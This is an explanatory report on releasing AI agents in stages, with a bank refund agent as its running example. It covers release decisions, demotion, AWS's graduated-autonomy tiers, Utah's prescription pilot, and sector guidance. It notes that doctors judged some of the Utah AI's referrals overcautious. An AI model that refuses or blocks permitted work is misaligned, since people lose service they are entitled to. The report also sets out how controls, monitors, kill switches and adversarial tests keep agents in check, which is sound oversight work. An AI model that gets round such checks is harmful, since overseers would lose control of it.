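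If the attackers break 90% of weak systems and 10% of sound ones, they are nine times as likely to fail against a sound system as against a weak one. In Kaur's calculation, that one campaign provides as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary test cases for distinguishing a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. If the attackers break 90% of both kinds of system, their failure is no evidence either way. These rates are illustrative, and few institutions know how good their attackers are.

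### The release decision

Once the test evidence is in, someone has to decide what to release. Under the FCA's rules for trading firms, a person designated by senior management must authorise each new algorithm and each substantial update. The firm must also set limits in advance on the price, value and number of orders. US government systems follow a similar procedure under NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), in which an authorising official grants an "authorization to operate". According to Crucial Exams' *ISC2 Governance, Risk and Compliance (CGRC) Practice Question*, from an exam-preparation site, the required document contains the decision, its termination date, and the terms and conditions.

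The bank's first release decision might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action class | Refunds of up to 50 dollars for double charges that the ledger confirms |
| Limit | 120 refunds and 6,000 dollars a day |
| Evidence | Acceptance test results, 300 shadow cases with no wrong refund, and the attackers' report |
| Signatory | Head of dispute operations, after the risk team confirms the results |
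| Conditions | This model version and these tools only; staff check one refund in twenty |
| Dates | 15 April to 14 July |

This is a sensible class to start with because the bank can check the facts against its ledger and the sums are small. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) likewise suggests standing permissions for routine, low-stakes tasks that are easy to reverse, and permissions that vary with risk for tasks in areas such as healthcare. Releasing one class at a time also makes a later problem easier to trace. If the bank released small refunds and customer letters on the same day and complaints then doubled, it would have to work out which release had caused the increase.

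The head of dispute operations is accountable for the refunds but also gains five staff hours a day from the release, so the risk team should confirm the results. The agent must have no part in the decision. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) has the same rule for each skill an agent learns. Promotion requires evidence of competence and a recorded human authorisation, and the agent can't promote itself.

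An expiry date forces the bank to look at fresh evidence. If the agent pays 100 refunds a day and staff check one in twenty, they will have checked 325 by 14 July. If all 325 were correct, that supports a failure rate below 1%, this time based on real payments. If nobody renews the decision, the control layer goes back to sending every refund to an officer.

### Demotion and retesting

Demotion should be quicker than promotion, because a late demotion may do much more harm than a mistaken one, which takes up some staff time. In *The Digital Apprentice*, the system automatically demotes a skill when quality falls. Under a simple version in the FCA's rules, a trading system must disable itself after a set number of repeated executions and stay off until a designated member of staff switches it back on.

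Some events should trigger demotion the first time they happen, such as a refund above the ceiling, a payment with no log entry, or a sign that someone else is using the agent's credential. Each means a control has failed, so the bank no longer knows its largest possible loss.

Ordinary mistakes need a more tolerant rule. If 0.5% of the agent's refunds are wrong, a bank that demoted it for each one would do so about every two working days, even though the losses would average at most 25 dollars a day. The bank could instead demote the agent when three of the latest 100 checked refunds are wrong. An agent with a 0.5% failure rate has about a 1% chance of reaching three in any 100 checks, while one whose rate has risen to 5% has an 88% chance. At five checks a day, 100 checks take four weeks. Checking one refund in five during the first month would cut this to one week.

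In *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), a design for running computer networks, the system also starts a review if staff repeatedly reverse an agent's actions, and that review may lead to the agent's demotion. At the bank, the equivalent would be a series of refunds that officers later have to recover.

Demotion must also apply to actions that are already waiting. The gate can catch them by repeating its checks just before payment. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes a more general method, which numbers each version of an agent's authority and rejects any action with an old number. For example, it would reject a trading order that was queued before the firm cut the agent's limit. Shajari tested the method on a simulated trading system. The test shows that the mechanism can work, but it doesn't measure how much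 harm the method would prevent.

The release decision covers only what the bank tested, so a change to the agent or its surroundings can invalidate earlier evidence. In an example from *Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, an agent automatically loses some autonomy after a model upgrade worsens its results. The EU markets regulator, ESMA (2026), issued a non-binding briefing on algorithmic trading, including the use of AI. According to Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading*, firms must test each trading strategy before using it and again after any material change.

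| What changes | Treatment of the agent | What the bank repeats |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor replaces the model | Officers approve every refund | The shadow trial and the deliberate attacks |
| The agent gets a new tool | Officers approve every action the tool could affect | The tests of forbidden actions, stopping and undoing |
| Staff want a higher limit | The old limit stays in force | The forbidden-action test at the new limit, then a new release decision |
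| A new kind of fraud appears | Officers approve disputes of that type | Shadow cases and attacks that include the fraud |

The last row matters because an agent can become unsafe without changing. Shajari gives the example of a trading agent that a firm tests in calm markets and then uses during a crash. For a planned model upgrade, the bank can avoid a gap by running the new version in a shadow trial while the old one keeps working, but only if its contract lets it keep the old version.

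### A worked mechanism from AWS

Amazon Web Services (AWS) combines many of these parts in a design for its own customers. AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes a score from 0 to 100, which software calculates from the agent's latest 50 actions. Accuracy makes up 25% of the score, safety, consistency and compliance 20% each, and efficiency 15%. The score places the agent in one of four tiers:

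| Tier | Score | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Probation | 0–40 | Read and list only |
| Supervised | 41–70 | Write, with human approval for high-risk actions |
| Trusted | 71–90 | Execute and modify, with anomalies flagged for review |
| Autonomous | 91–100 | Everything, with checks only afterwards |

Every agent starts on probation, however well it did in tests. To move up, it must stay above the threshold for a full window of 50 actions and score five points more than it needs to stay in the tier. It moves down immediately if its safety score falls below a minimum or the system detects prompt injection. A gateway outside the agent enforces the tier by blocking forbidden tools.

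Each change to the agent's instructions, settings or tools triggers a new round of tests, and a single unauthorised tool call in an adversarial test blocks the new version. In live use, the system mixes fake cases with known answers into the real ones. To stop the agent in an emergency, operators activate one rule that denies everything, which typically takes effect within seconds.

The bank could adopt the gateway, the fake cases, the release tests and the rapid demotion almost unchanged. The promotion rule is much weaker. After fifty clean actions, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%, which for the refund agent would mean 24 wrong refunds a day. The agent prepares 50 refunds in an hour, so it could reach that count very quickly. AWS also scores the agent as a whole, so good work on small refunds could earn it access to large ones. AWS doesn't mention anyone signing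 off on a promotion.

The weighted score also has a gap, because AWS sets a separate minimum for safety but not for accuracy. If a "trusted" agent's accuracy fell to zero while its other scores stayed perfect, its total would be 75 and it would remain trusted. Such a large drop would probably lower the other scores too, and customers can change the weights, but a bank should set its own minimum for accuracy. AWS sells the products used in the design and reports no results from using the design.

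### How the process goes wrong

Some pilots continue indefinitely, with nobody responsible for deciding what happens next, while officers come to depend on the agent's drafts. The bank then pays for review it may not need, and may have let its fallback deteriorate without ever running the supplier test. The dated plan described earlier helps prevent this, provided it also lets the signatory close the project.

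A bank can also pass its tests without showing that its controls work in practice. A settings page may show an approval threshold of 50 dollars, but Zhao points out that a configuration shows only what an agent could do, so the bank needs the record of a run to see what the agent did. A vendor's certificate is similarly limited evidence, as is a stop drill in which everyone knew the time and had the right screen open. The bank can ask for the raw records of each test and have someone outside the project repeat one of the six without notice.

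Permissions often grow without anyone deciding that they should. The tianpan.co post describes teams that grant broad access during development to avoid frustrating permission errors, intending to restrict it later. In the procurement scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies, the organisation checked the agent's permissions only at launch. Permissions that look harmless separately may also be dangerous together. For example, an agent that can both correct a customer's account details and pay 50-dollar refunds can send money to an account of its choosing. Each month the bank should compare what the agent's credentials can do with what the release decisions allow, and test new permissions in combination with old ones.

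The pressure to release is greatest just before a deadline. If the bank has told investors that the agent will be paying refunds by the end of June, a tester who finds a fault on 28 June will hear that it is minor. People may then rerun a failed test until it passes, drop awkward cases from the shadow trial or call an inconclusive result a pass. The bank can make this harder by keeping every failed run on file and having the testers report to someone who isn't responsible for the deadline. If the signatory decides to release the agent despite a failed test, they should name the failure in the written decision, so that it is clear who accepted the risk.

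## How finance, healthcare, industry and government apply the rule

The bank has had to choose its own tests, pass marks and expiry dates, but regulators and security agencies in several sectors have written about parts of the problem. An institution using their guidance will want to know what its AI may read, which actions need a person's approval, what someone has to verify first, and whether any of the guidance is binding.

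### Finance

In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2026) proposed 12 practices for financial institutions in its consultation report *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence*. They include board oversight, risk assessment, data governance, performance management and human oversight, according to Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on 'sound' AI practices for financial institutions* (2026). Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI* (2026) explains that the first four should inform decisions about whether, how and at what scale to adopt an AI technology. These four relate most closely to a release decision, because letting the refund agent pay refunds under 50 dollars on its own would be a decision about scale.

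The FSB describes the practices as a "menu" that institutions "could apply", and it has no power to bind a bank. Comments closed on 22 July, and the practices were still a proposal when the FSB published the responses in August. Certavixx objected that the menu lets a bank offset weak practices with strong ones. The FSB asked whether it had struck the right balance between AI in general and newer kinds such as agents, so its advice on agents may change.

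US bank supervisors have issued more detailed guidance, but it does not cover AI agents. The Federal Reserve and two other agencies jointly issued the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) on 17 April 2026. It replaced 2011 guidance on model risk, which is the risk of losing money because a model is wrong or someone misuses it. The Federal Reserve expects it to matter most to banks with over 30 billion dollars in assets. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", as quoted in American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*.

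At the bank, this oddly means that the guidance would normally cover an older statistical model that only gives each dispute a fraud score, but does not cover the refund agent, which may one day move money.

Although SR 26-2 excludes agents, supervisors still expect banks to apply their general risk management to them, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. The guidance wouldn't be strictly binding even if it covered agents. KPMG (2026) reports that supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but will do so when poor risk management is linked to unsafe practices or a violation of law. An examiner therefore couldn't cite SR 26-2 against the bank for skipping a shadow trial, but could object if the bank had never tested its refund ceiling and the agent then paid out thousands of dollars through an unchecked route.

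Waiting has some merit, because detailed rules written in April 2026 might already fit agents badly. The supervisors plan to ask banks for information about their use of AI, including agents, before deciding what to do next. Until then, each bank has to set its own threshold for human approval, and may not be able to insure against setting it wrong. American Banker cites a finding that standard policies leave significant gaps in coverage for lawsuits over generative AI.

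Some banks have already acted without a rule. According to Reuters, several large and mid-sized US banks set up internal teams to examine their systems after the OpenAI incidents. They were already blocking outside companies' agents from operating in customer accounts and making transactions. Now they are restricting their own agents' credentials, separating agents from critical systems, keeping test environments away from daily operations, and bringing agents into the programmes that manage staff identities and access.

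At least one of these measures is stricter than read-only operation. One source told Reuters that banks are keeping passwords and records out of agents' reach, so some agents can't even read certain records. The same source described limits on how long agents can keep working. The refund agent could be limited in a similar way, with credentials that work only during the officers' shift. An attacker who took it over at midnight then couldn't use it until the next shift began.

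The banks are also preparing backup plans for shutting an agent down, which would help them pass the drill for losing a supplier. But all of this comes from unnamed sources, some of it from one person, and the account doesn't give figures for the limits or establish how many banks have tested them. In finance, the binding rules closest to a release decision are still those for trading algorithms, which don't apply to refunds.

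### Silent trials in hospitals

A silent trial is a hospital's version of a shadow trial, in which clinicians don't see the AI's predictions about their patients. *The Silent Trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) shows why such trials are useful. The team had built a model at a children's hospital in Toronto to predict which infants with a swollen kidney had an obstruction. Its score was the probability that it would rank an infant with an obstruction above one without. The score fell from 0.90 on the data used to develop the model to 0.50 in the silent trial, which is no better than chance.

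The new patients differed in age and in which kidney was affected, and the format of the images had changed. After the team corrected for these differences, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent trial data. A test on old records would not have revealed the problem. The failure affected no infant's treatment because no clinician had seen the predictions.

A silent trial needs only read access to patient records, so it fits the read-only stage. Like the bank's shadow trial, it tests the AI's accuracy but not the controls. Silent trials are a voluntary research practice, so a hospital that wants to apply the rest of the rule has to add its own tests of permissions, logs and the ability to stop the AI.

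### Utah's prescription pilot

The clearest public example of staged release is in Utah, where an AI from the company Doctronic has been renewing prescriptions since January 2026. The state and the company set the terms in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both signed in October 2025 despite the word "Draft" in its title. The agreement runs for 12 months and can be extended once, by up to 12 more.

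| Phase | Patients | Doctors' review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives the renewal |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The AI may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances, and it must pass complicated cases to a doctor. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists see a label on each renewal from the AI. These limits define an action class, much as the bank's limit on small refunds for double charges does.

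The class is still very broad. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) counts 192 drugs, for conditions including high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. If each of the first 250 patients renews one drug, the average will be 1.3 patients per drug, with more for common drugs and none for some others. The list includes both vitamin D and blood thinners, and good decisions about vitamin D are little evidence that decisions about blood thinners will also be good.

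Medical Economics (2026) reported that doctors would review the first 250 decisions in each drug class, which is much stricter than the signed agreement's requirement of 250 patients in total. The agreement's list has at least nine classes, so the reported version would have required at least 2,250 reviews before the AI could act alone on all of them. By the rule of three, 250 patients without a wrong decision would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 1.2%.

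The sources also disagree about Phase Two. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check a 10% sample, whereas the agreement requires doctors to review every decision. With 1,000 patients and no errors found, a full review would support a failure rate below 0.3%, while a 10% sample would only support a rate below 3%.

#### What the AI can see

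The patient uploads a photo of the label or the pill bottle, and the AI asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent tests. It also checks Surescripts, a prescription information network, for a more recent prescription. If it finds a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a doctor.

This is much less than a full medical record. In its May 2026 *Policy Memorandum*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy weighed whether the pilot should depend on access to the record held by the patient's usual provider. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, lists better requirements on records among improvements to the pilot.

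The case shows that less access is not always safer. An AI that can't open the patient's record can't leak it, but it may also renew a drug without seeing a worrying kidney test that the patient forgot to mention. Even under least privilege, prescribing may require quite a lot of access. The refund agent would have the same problem if the bank hid merchants' replies from it.

#### The first results

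TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the state's figures for the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewing the prescription in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information on the rest. They considered 69% of the referrals appropriate and 31% overcautious.

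When the first doctor wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two accepted 97% of the renewals the AI recommended. Out of 1,000 requests, the AI would recommend about 720 renewals. The first doctor would accept 655, the second would accept about 43 more, and neither would accept the remaining 22.

According to the state's slides, doctors also agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This is a fair comparison, since a perfect score is impossible when experts differ. But the 97% figure counts a split between two doctors as a success for the AI, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. They also judged each renewal on the information the AI had collected, so they might have had no way of knowing if it failed to ask about a symptom.

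In Phase One, the doctors reviewed recommendations the AI had already made, so it was not a silent trial either. The experiments on human approval give some reason to think that this raises agreement. The state has started an independent evaluation and arranged for a third party to validate the company's data, which should help with the reviewers' conflict of interest.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious incidents in roughly the first three months. Doctronic rated its disagreements with doctors as minor to moderate risk at worst. Outside testers who attacked the system found potential vulnerabilities. The Office concluded that safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm to "typical users", but this does not address what a determined attacker could do.

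#### Who decides on the next phase

In a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the pilot immediately. The board complained that nobody had consulted it beforehand and warned that patients who renew drugs without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Officials refused to suspend it in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), because a doctor was already reviewing every renewal.

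That is a reasonable defence of Phase One, provided the doctors review carefully, but it doesn't settle whether the AI should move to Phase Two. Officials promised that the company would first have to demonstrate "consistent safety", so reaching 250 patients isn't enough. But the agreement's benchmarks only specify what to measure, such as how often the AI agrees with doctors. They set no pass mark, so officials could call the 91% either a pass or a fail. About seven months in, the pilot was still in Phase One.

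The state's control over the pilot is more legal than operational. Doctronic runs the AI, the monitoring system and the doctors' review, and sends the state a monthly report. The state may end the agreement at any time and for any reason, which removes the company's protection from enforcement but doesn't switch off the software. The bank would fail its own stopping test if it could only withdraw a vendor's legal permission and wait for the vendor to comply.

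The agreement binds Doctronic and waives certain state rules for it alone. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) notes that state and federal laws technically don't allow AI to handle prescriptions, but that the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. The state programme is growing. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) names three more companies with AI pilots and two health systems that have signed on. The state's slides mention about 40 new proposals awaiting evaluation, which will test how closely officials can examine each one.

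### Industrial plant

Operational technology is the hardware and software that runs physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and dam gates. Mistakes there can injure people, so the advice is strict. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with eight partner agencies, includes the strongest form of read-only access in any of these sectors.

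The agencies encourage operators to push data out of the plant for an AI to use, without giving the AI persistent access to the plant's network. At a power station, for example, sensors on a generator might record its vibration and temperature. Every minute, a computer inside the plant sends a copy of the readings to a data store on the office network. The AI reads the copy and warns that a bearing is wearing out, and the maintenance team decides what to do.

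An attacker who took over this AI could read the copied data and issue false warnings, but would have no connection to the generator. The bank gets a similar benefit if it gives its refund agent a copy of the ledger instead of a read-only account on the live one.

The agencies also advise care over which data leaves the plant, and recommend not sharing sensitive data with AI models, especially ones that outside companies host. Network diagrams, equipment lists and safety documents stay useful to an attacker for years. A temperature reading is usually out of date within minutes, although a model trained on it may retain traces for much longer.

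#### Human decisions and machine speed

Citing safety and delay, the agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop. They add that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments, because the models can produce plausible but false information.

They are less strict about other kinds of AI. Small predictive models already run inside some local controllers, where they balance loads or spot unusual readings. Language models typically belong on the business networks, where they work on exported data. This distinction doesn't apply to the bank, whose refund agent is entirely a language model.

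Human approval can't cover every industrial decision. If a pressure valve has to open within a tenth of a second, a person is too slow and a language model is too unreliable. Conventional automatic safety systems do that job, and an operator has little reason to replace them. The agencies want any process that uses AI to be able to revert to conventional automation or manual operation.

The agencies warn that staff who rely on AI may forget how to work manually, and suggest training them to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a voltage reading or their own senses. A technician can feel a machine's casing for vibration, but an officer who reads only the refund agent's summary has no independent evidence to check it against.

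#### Deciding in advance what counts as success

The guidance contains an invented assessment of an AI that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. Before choosing the product, the plant's staff write down what it has to achieve:

- downtime falls by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%
- false alarms are rare and come with enough context to act on
- data collection uses no more than 80% of the network's capacity
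- the system logs access and changes to the collected data

The main risk in the example is that staff replace parts too early, a fairly small loss because the AI only gives advice. The company would need much tougher criteria if the AI could shut the generator down. The agencies also recommend trying AI on test equipment first where possible, and checking for effects on safety, such as added delay.

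The agencies' advice also covers much of the sovereignty half of the rule. They say operators should control when a vendor's AI features are on or off, ask whether the product can run on site or without a constant internet connection, and know where their data is stored. They also caution that foreign suppliers may have to obey their own governments against a customer's interests.

All of this guidance is advisory. It gives operators little reason to treat human control as temporary, because verifying that the logs and permissions work doesn't make a language model reliable enough for safety decisions or a distant server fast enough to control a valve.

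### Singapore's framework for agents

Government offices can use the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which is addressed to any organisation that deploys agents. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) produced it, drawing on work with government agencies and leading companies.

IMDA distinguishes an agent's range of actions from its autonomy. The range depends on the agent's tools and permissions, including whether it can only read from a system or also write to it. Autonomy depends on the agent's instructions and on how much people are involved. The bank has to limit both, because a read-only agent can still have a lot of autonomy, for instance if it decides for itself which of 100,000 dispute files to open.

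IMDA describes four levels of human involvement, which would work like this for the refund agent:

| IMDA's level | When a person approves | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Every action | An officer approves each step, including lookups |
| Agent and human collaborate | Significant steps, such as a payment | An officer approves each refund and can take over the case |
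| Agent operates, human approves | Critical steps or failures | An officer approves only refunds above 50 dollars |
| Agent operates, human observes | Never | Staff check samples afterwards |

IMDA considers continuous oversight of all agents' work impractical at scale, so the framework recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions. It also recommends regular audits of whether that approval still works. The latest version suggests monitoring how often people override the agent and how quickly they respond. Both numbers are as hard to interpret here as they were in the study of code reviewers, so the bank would still need planted cases.

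IMDA advises organisations to test before deployment whether the agent completes tasks accurately, follows policy and uses its tools properly, and then to roll it out gradually with continuous monitoring. Together with IMDA's advice to limit access at the planning stage, these steps cover most of the staged half of the rule. IMDA also advises organisations to settle who is responsible for what, both internally and among their vendors. But the framework is guidance, so it doesn't bind ministries or banks, and IMDA calls it a "living document" that it expects to keep changing.

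### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is binding law, and it requires logs and human oversight for uses it classes as high-risk. These include assessing people's creditworthiness and deciding who is eligible for public benefits, so the requirements would apply to a government office's AI that recommends stopping a family's housing benefit. They probably wouldn't apply to the refund agent, because refunding a duplicate card charge isn't one of the listed uses.

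Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk AI system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the vendor, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The official in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely.

Article 26 sets duties for the institution that uses the system. The benefits office would have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep the logs for at least six months. It would also have to suspend use of the system if it had reason to think the system posed a serious risk.

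None of these three articles requires a read-only stage, and they don't generally require a person to approve each action. An official who can reverse the AI's decision afterwards may satisfy Article 14, although the family might already have missed a payment. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exemptions from this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

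The Act also leaves more to the vendor than the rule would. The vendor must assess the system's conformity before selling it, and for most of the listed uses it does this itself. The institution has to keep logs only if they are under its control. If the vendor holds them, the benefits office may comply with Article 26 and still be unable to find out on its own why a family lost its benefit.

These duties haven't started, because an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027, instead of August 2026, for the listed uses, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). A benefits office that introduces such an AI in January 2027 will have no duties under Articles 12, 14 or 26 for the first eleven months.

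### Which parts each sector adopts

None of these documents requires the whole rule. The industrial guidance comes closest on access and the operator's own control, but it is advisory and keeps decisions with humans indefinitely. Utah has the clearest stages, but the company holds most of the controls. The EU AI Act is legally binding but has no stages. Institutions can ignore both Singapore's framework and the six cyber agencies' cross-sector guidance without breaking any rule.

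An institution can bind itself to the rule through internal policy, and bind its vendor by writing the same terms into the contract. A bank's contract might allow only the bank's staff to change the approval threshold, and require the vendor to give 30 days' notice before replacing the model.

| Source | What the AI may read | What needs a person | What comes before wider use | Who holds the controls | Binding? |
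|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSB proposal | Left to data governance | Human oversight, as one item on a menu | Risk assessment | The institution's board oversees AI | No |
| SR 26-2 | Excludes agents | Excludes agents | Excludes agents | Excludes agents | Not for agents; general supervision still applies |
| US banks' measures | Restricted systems and records | Each bank decides | Testing in isolated environments | The bank | Only as each bank's own policy |
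| Silent trials | Current patients' data | Clinicians make every decision | Evidence of accuracy | Not part of the trial | No |
| Utah pilot | Label, prescription data and patient's answers | Every renewal in Phase One | Safety in each phase, with no set pass mark | Mostly the company; the state can end the agreement | Yes, on one company |
| Industrial guidance | Data pushed out of the plant | Most active control of equipment | Tests of safety and compatibility | The operator | No |
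| Singapore's framework | Only what the agent's permissions allow | High-stakes or irreversible actions | Tests of accuracy, policy and tool use | Shared, with responsibilities set out | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | No read-only stage | Oversight; two people for biometric matches | The provider's conformity assessment | Shared between provider and institution | Yes, from December 2027 |
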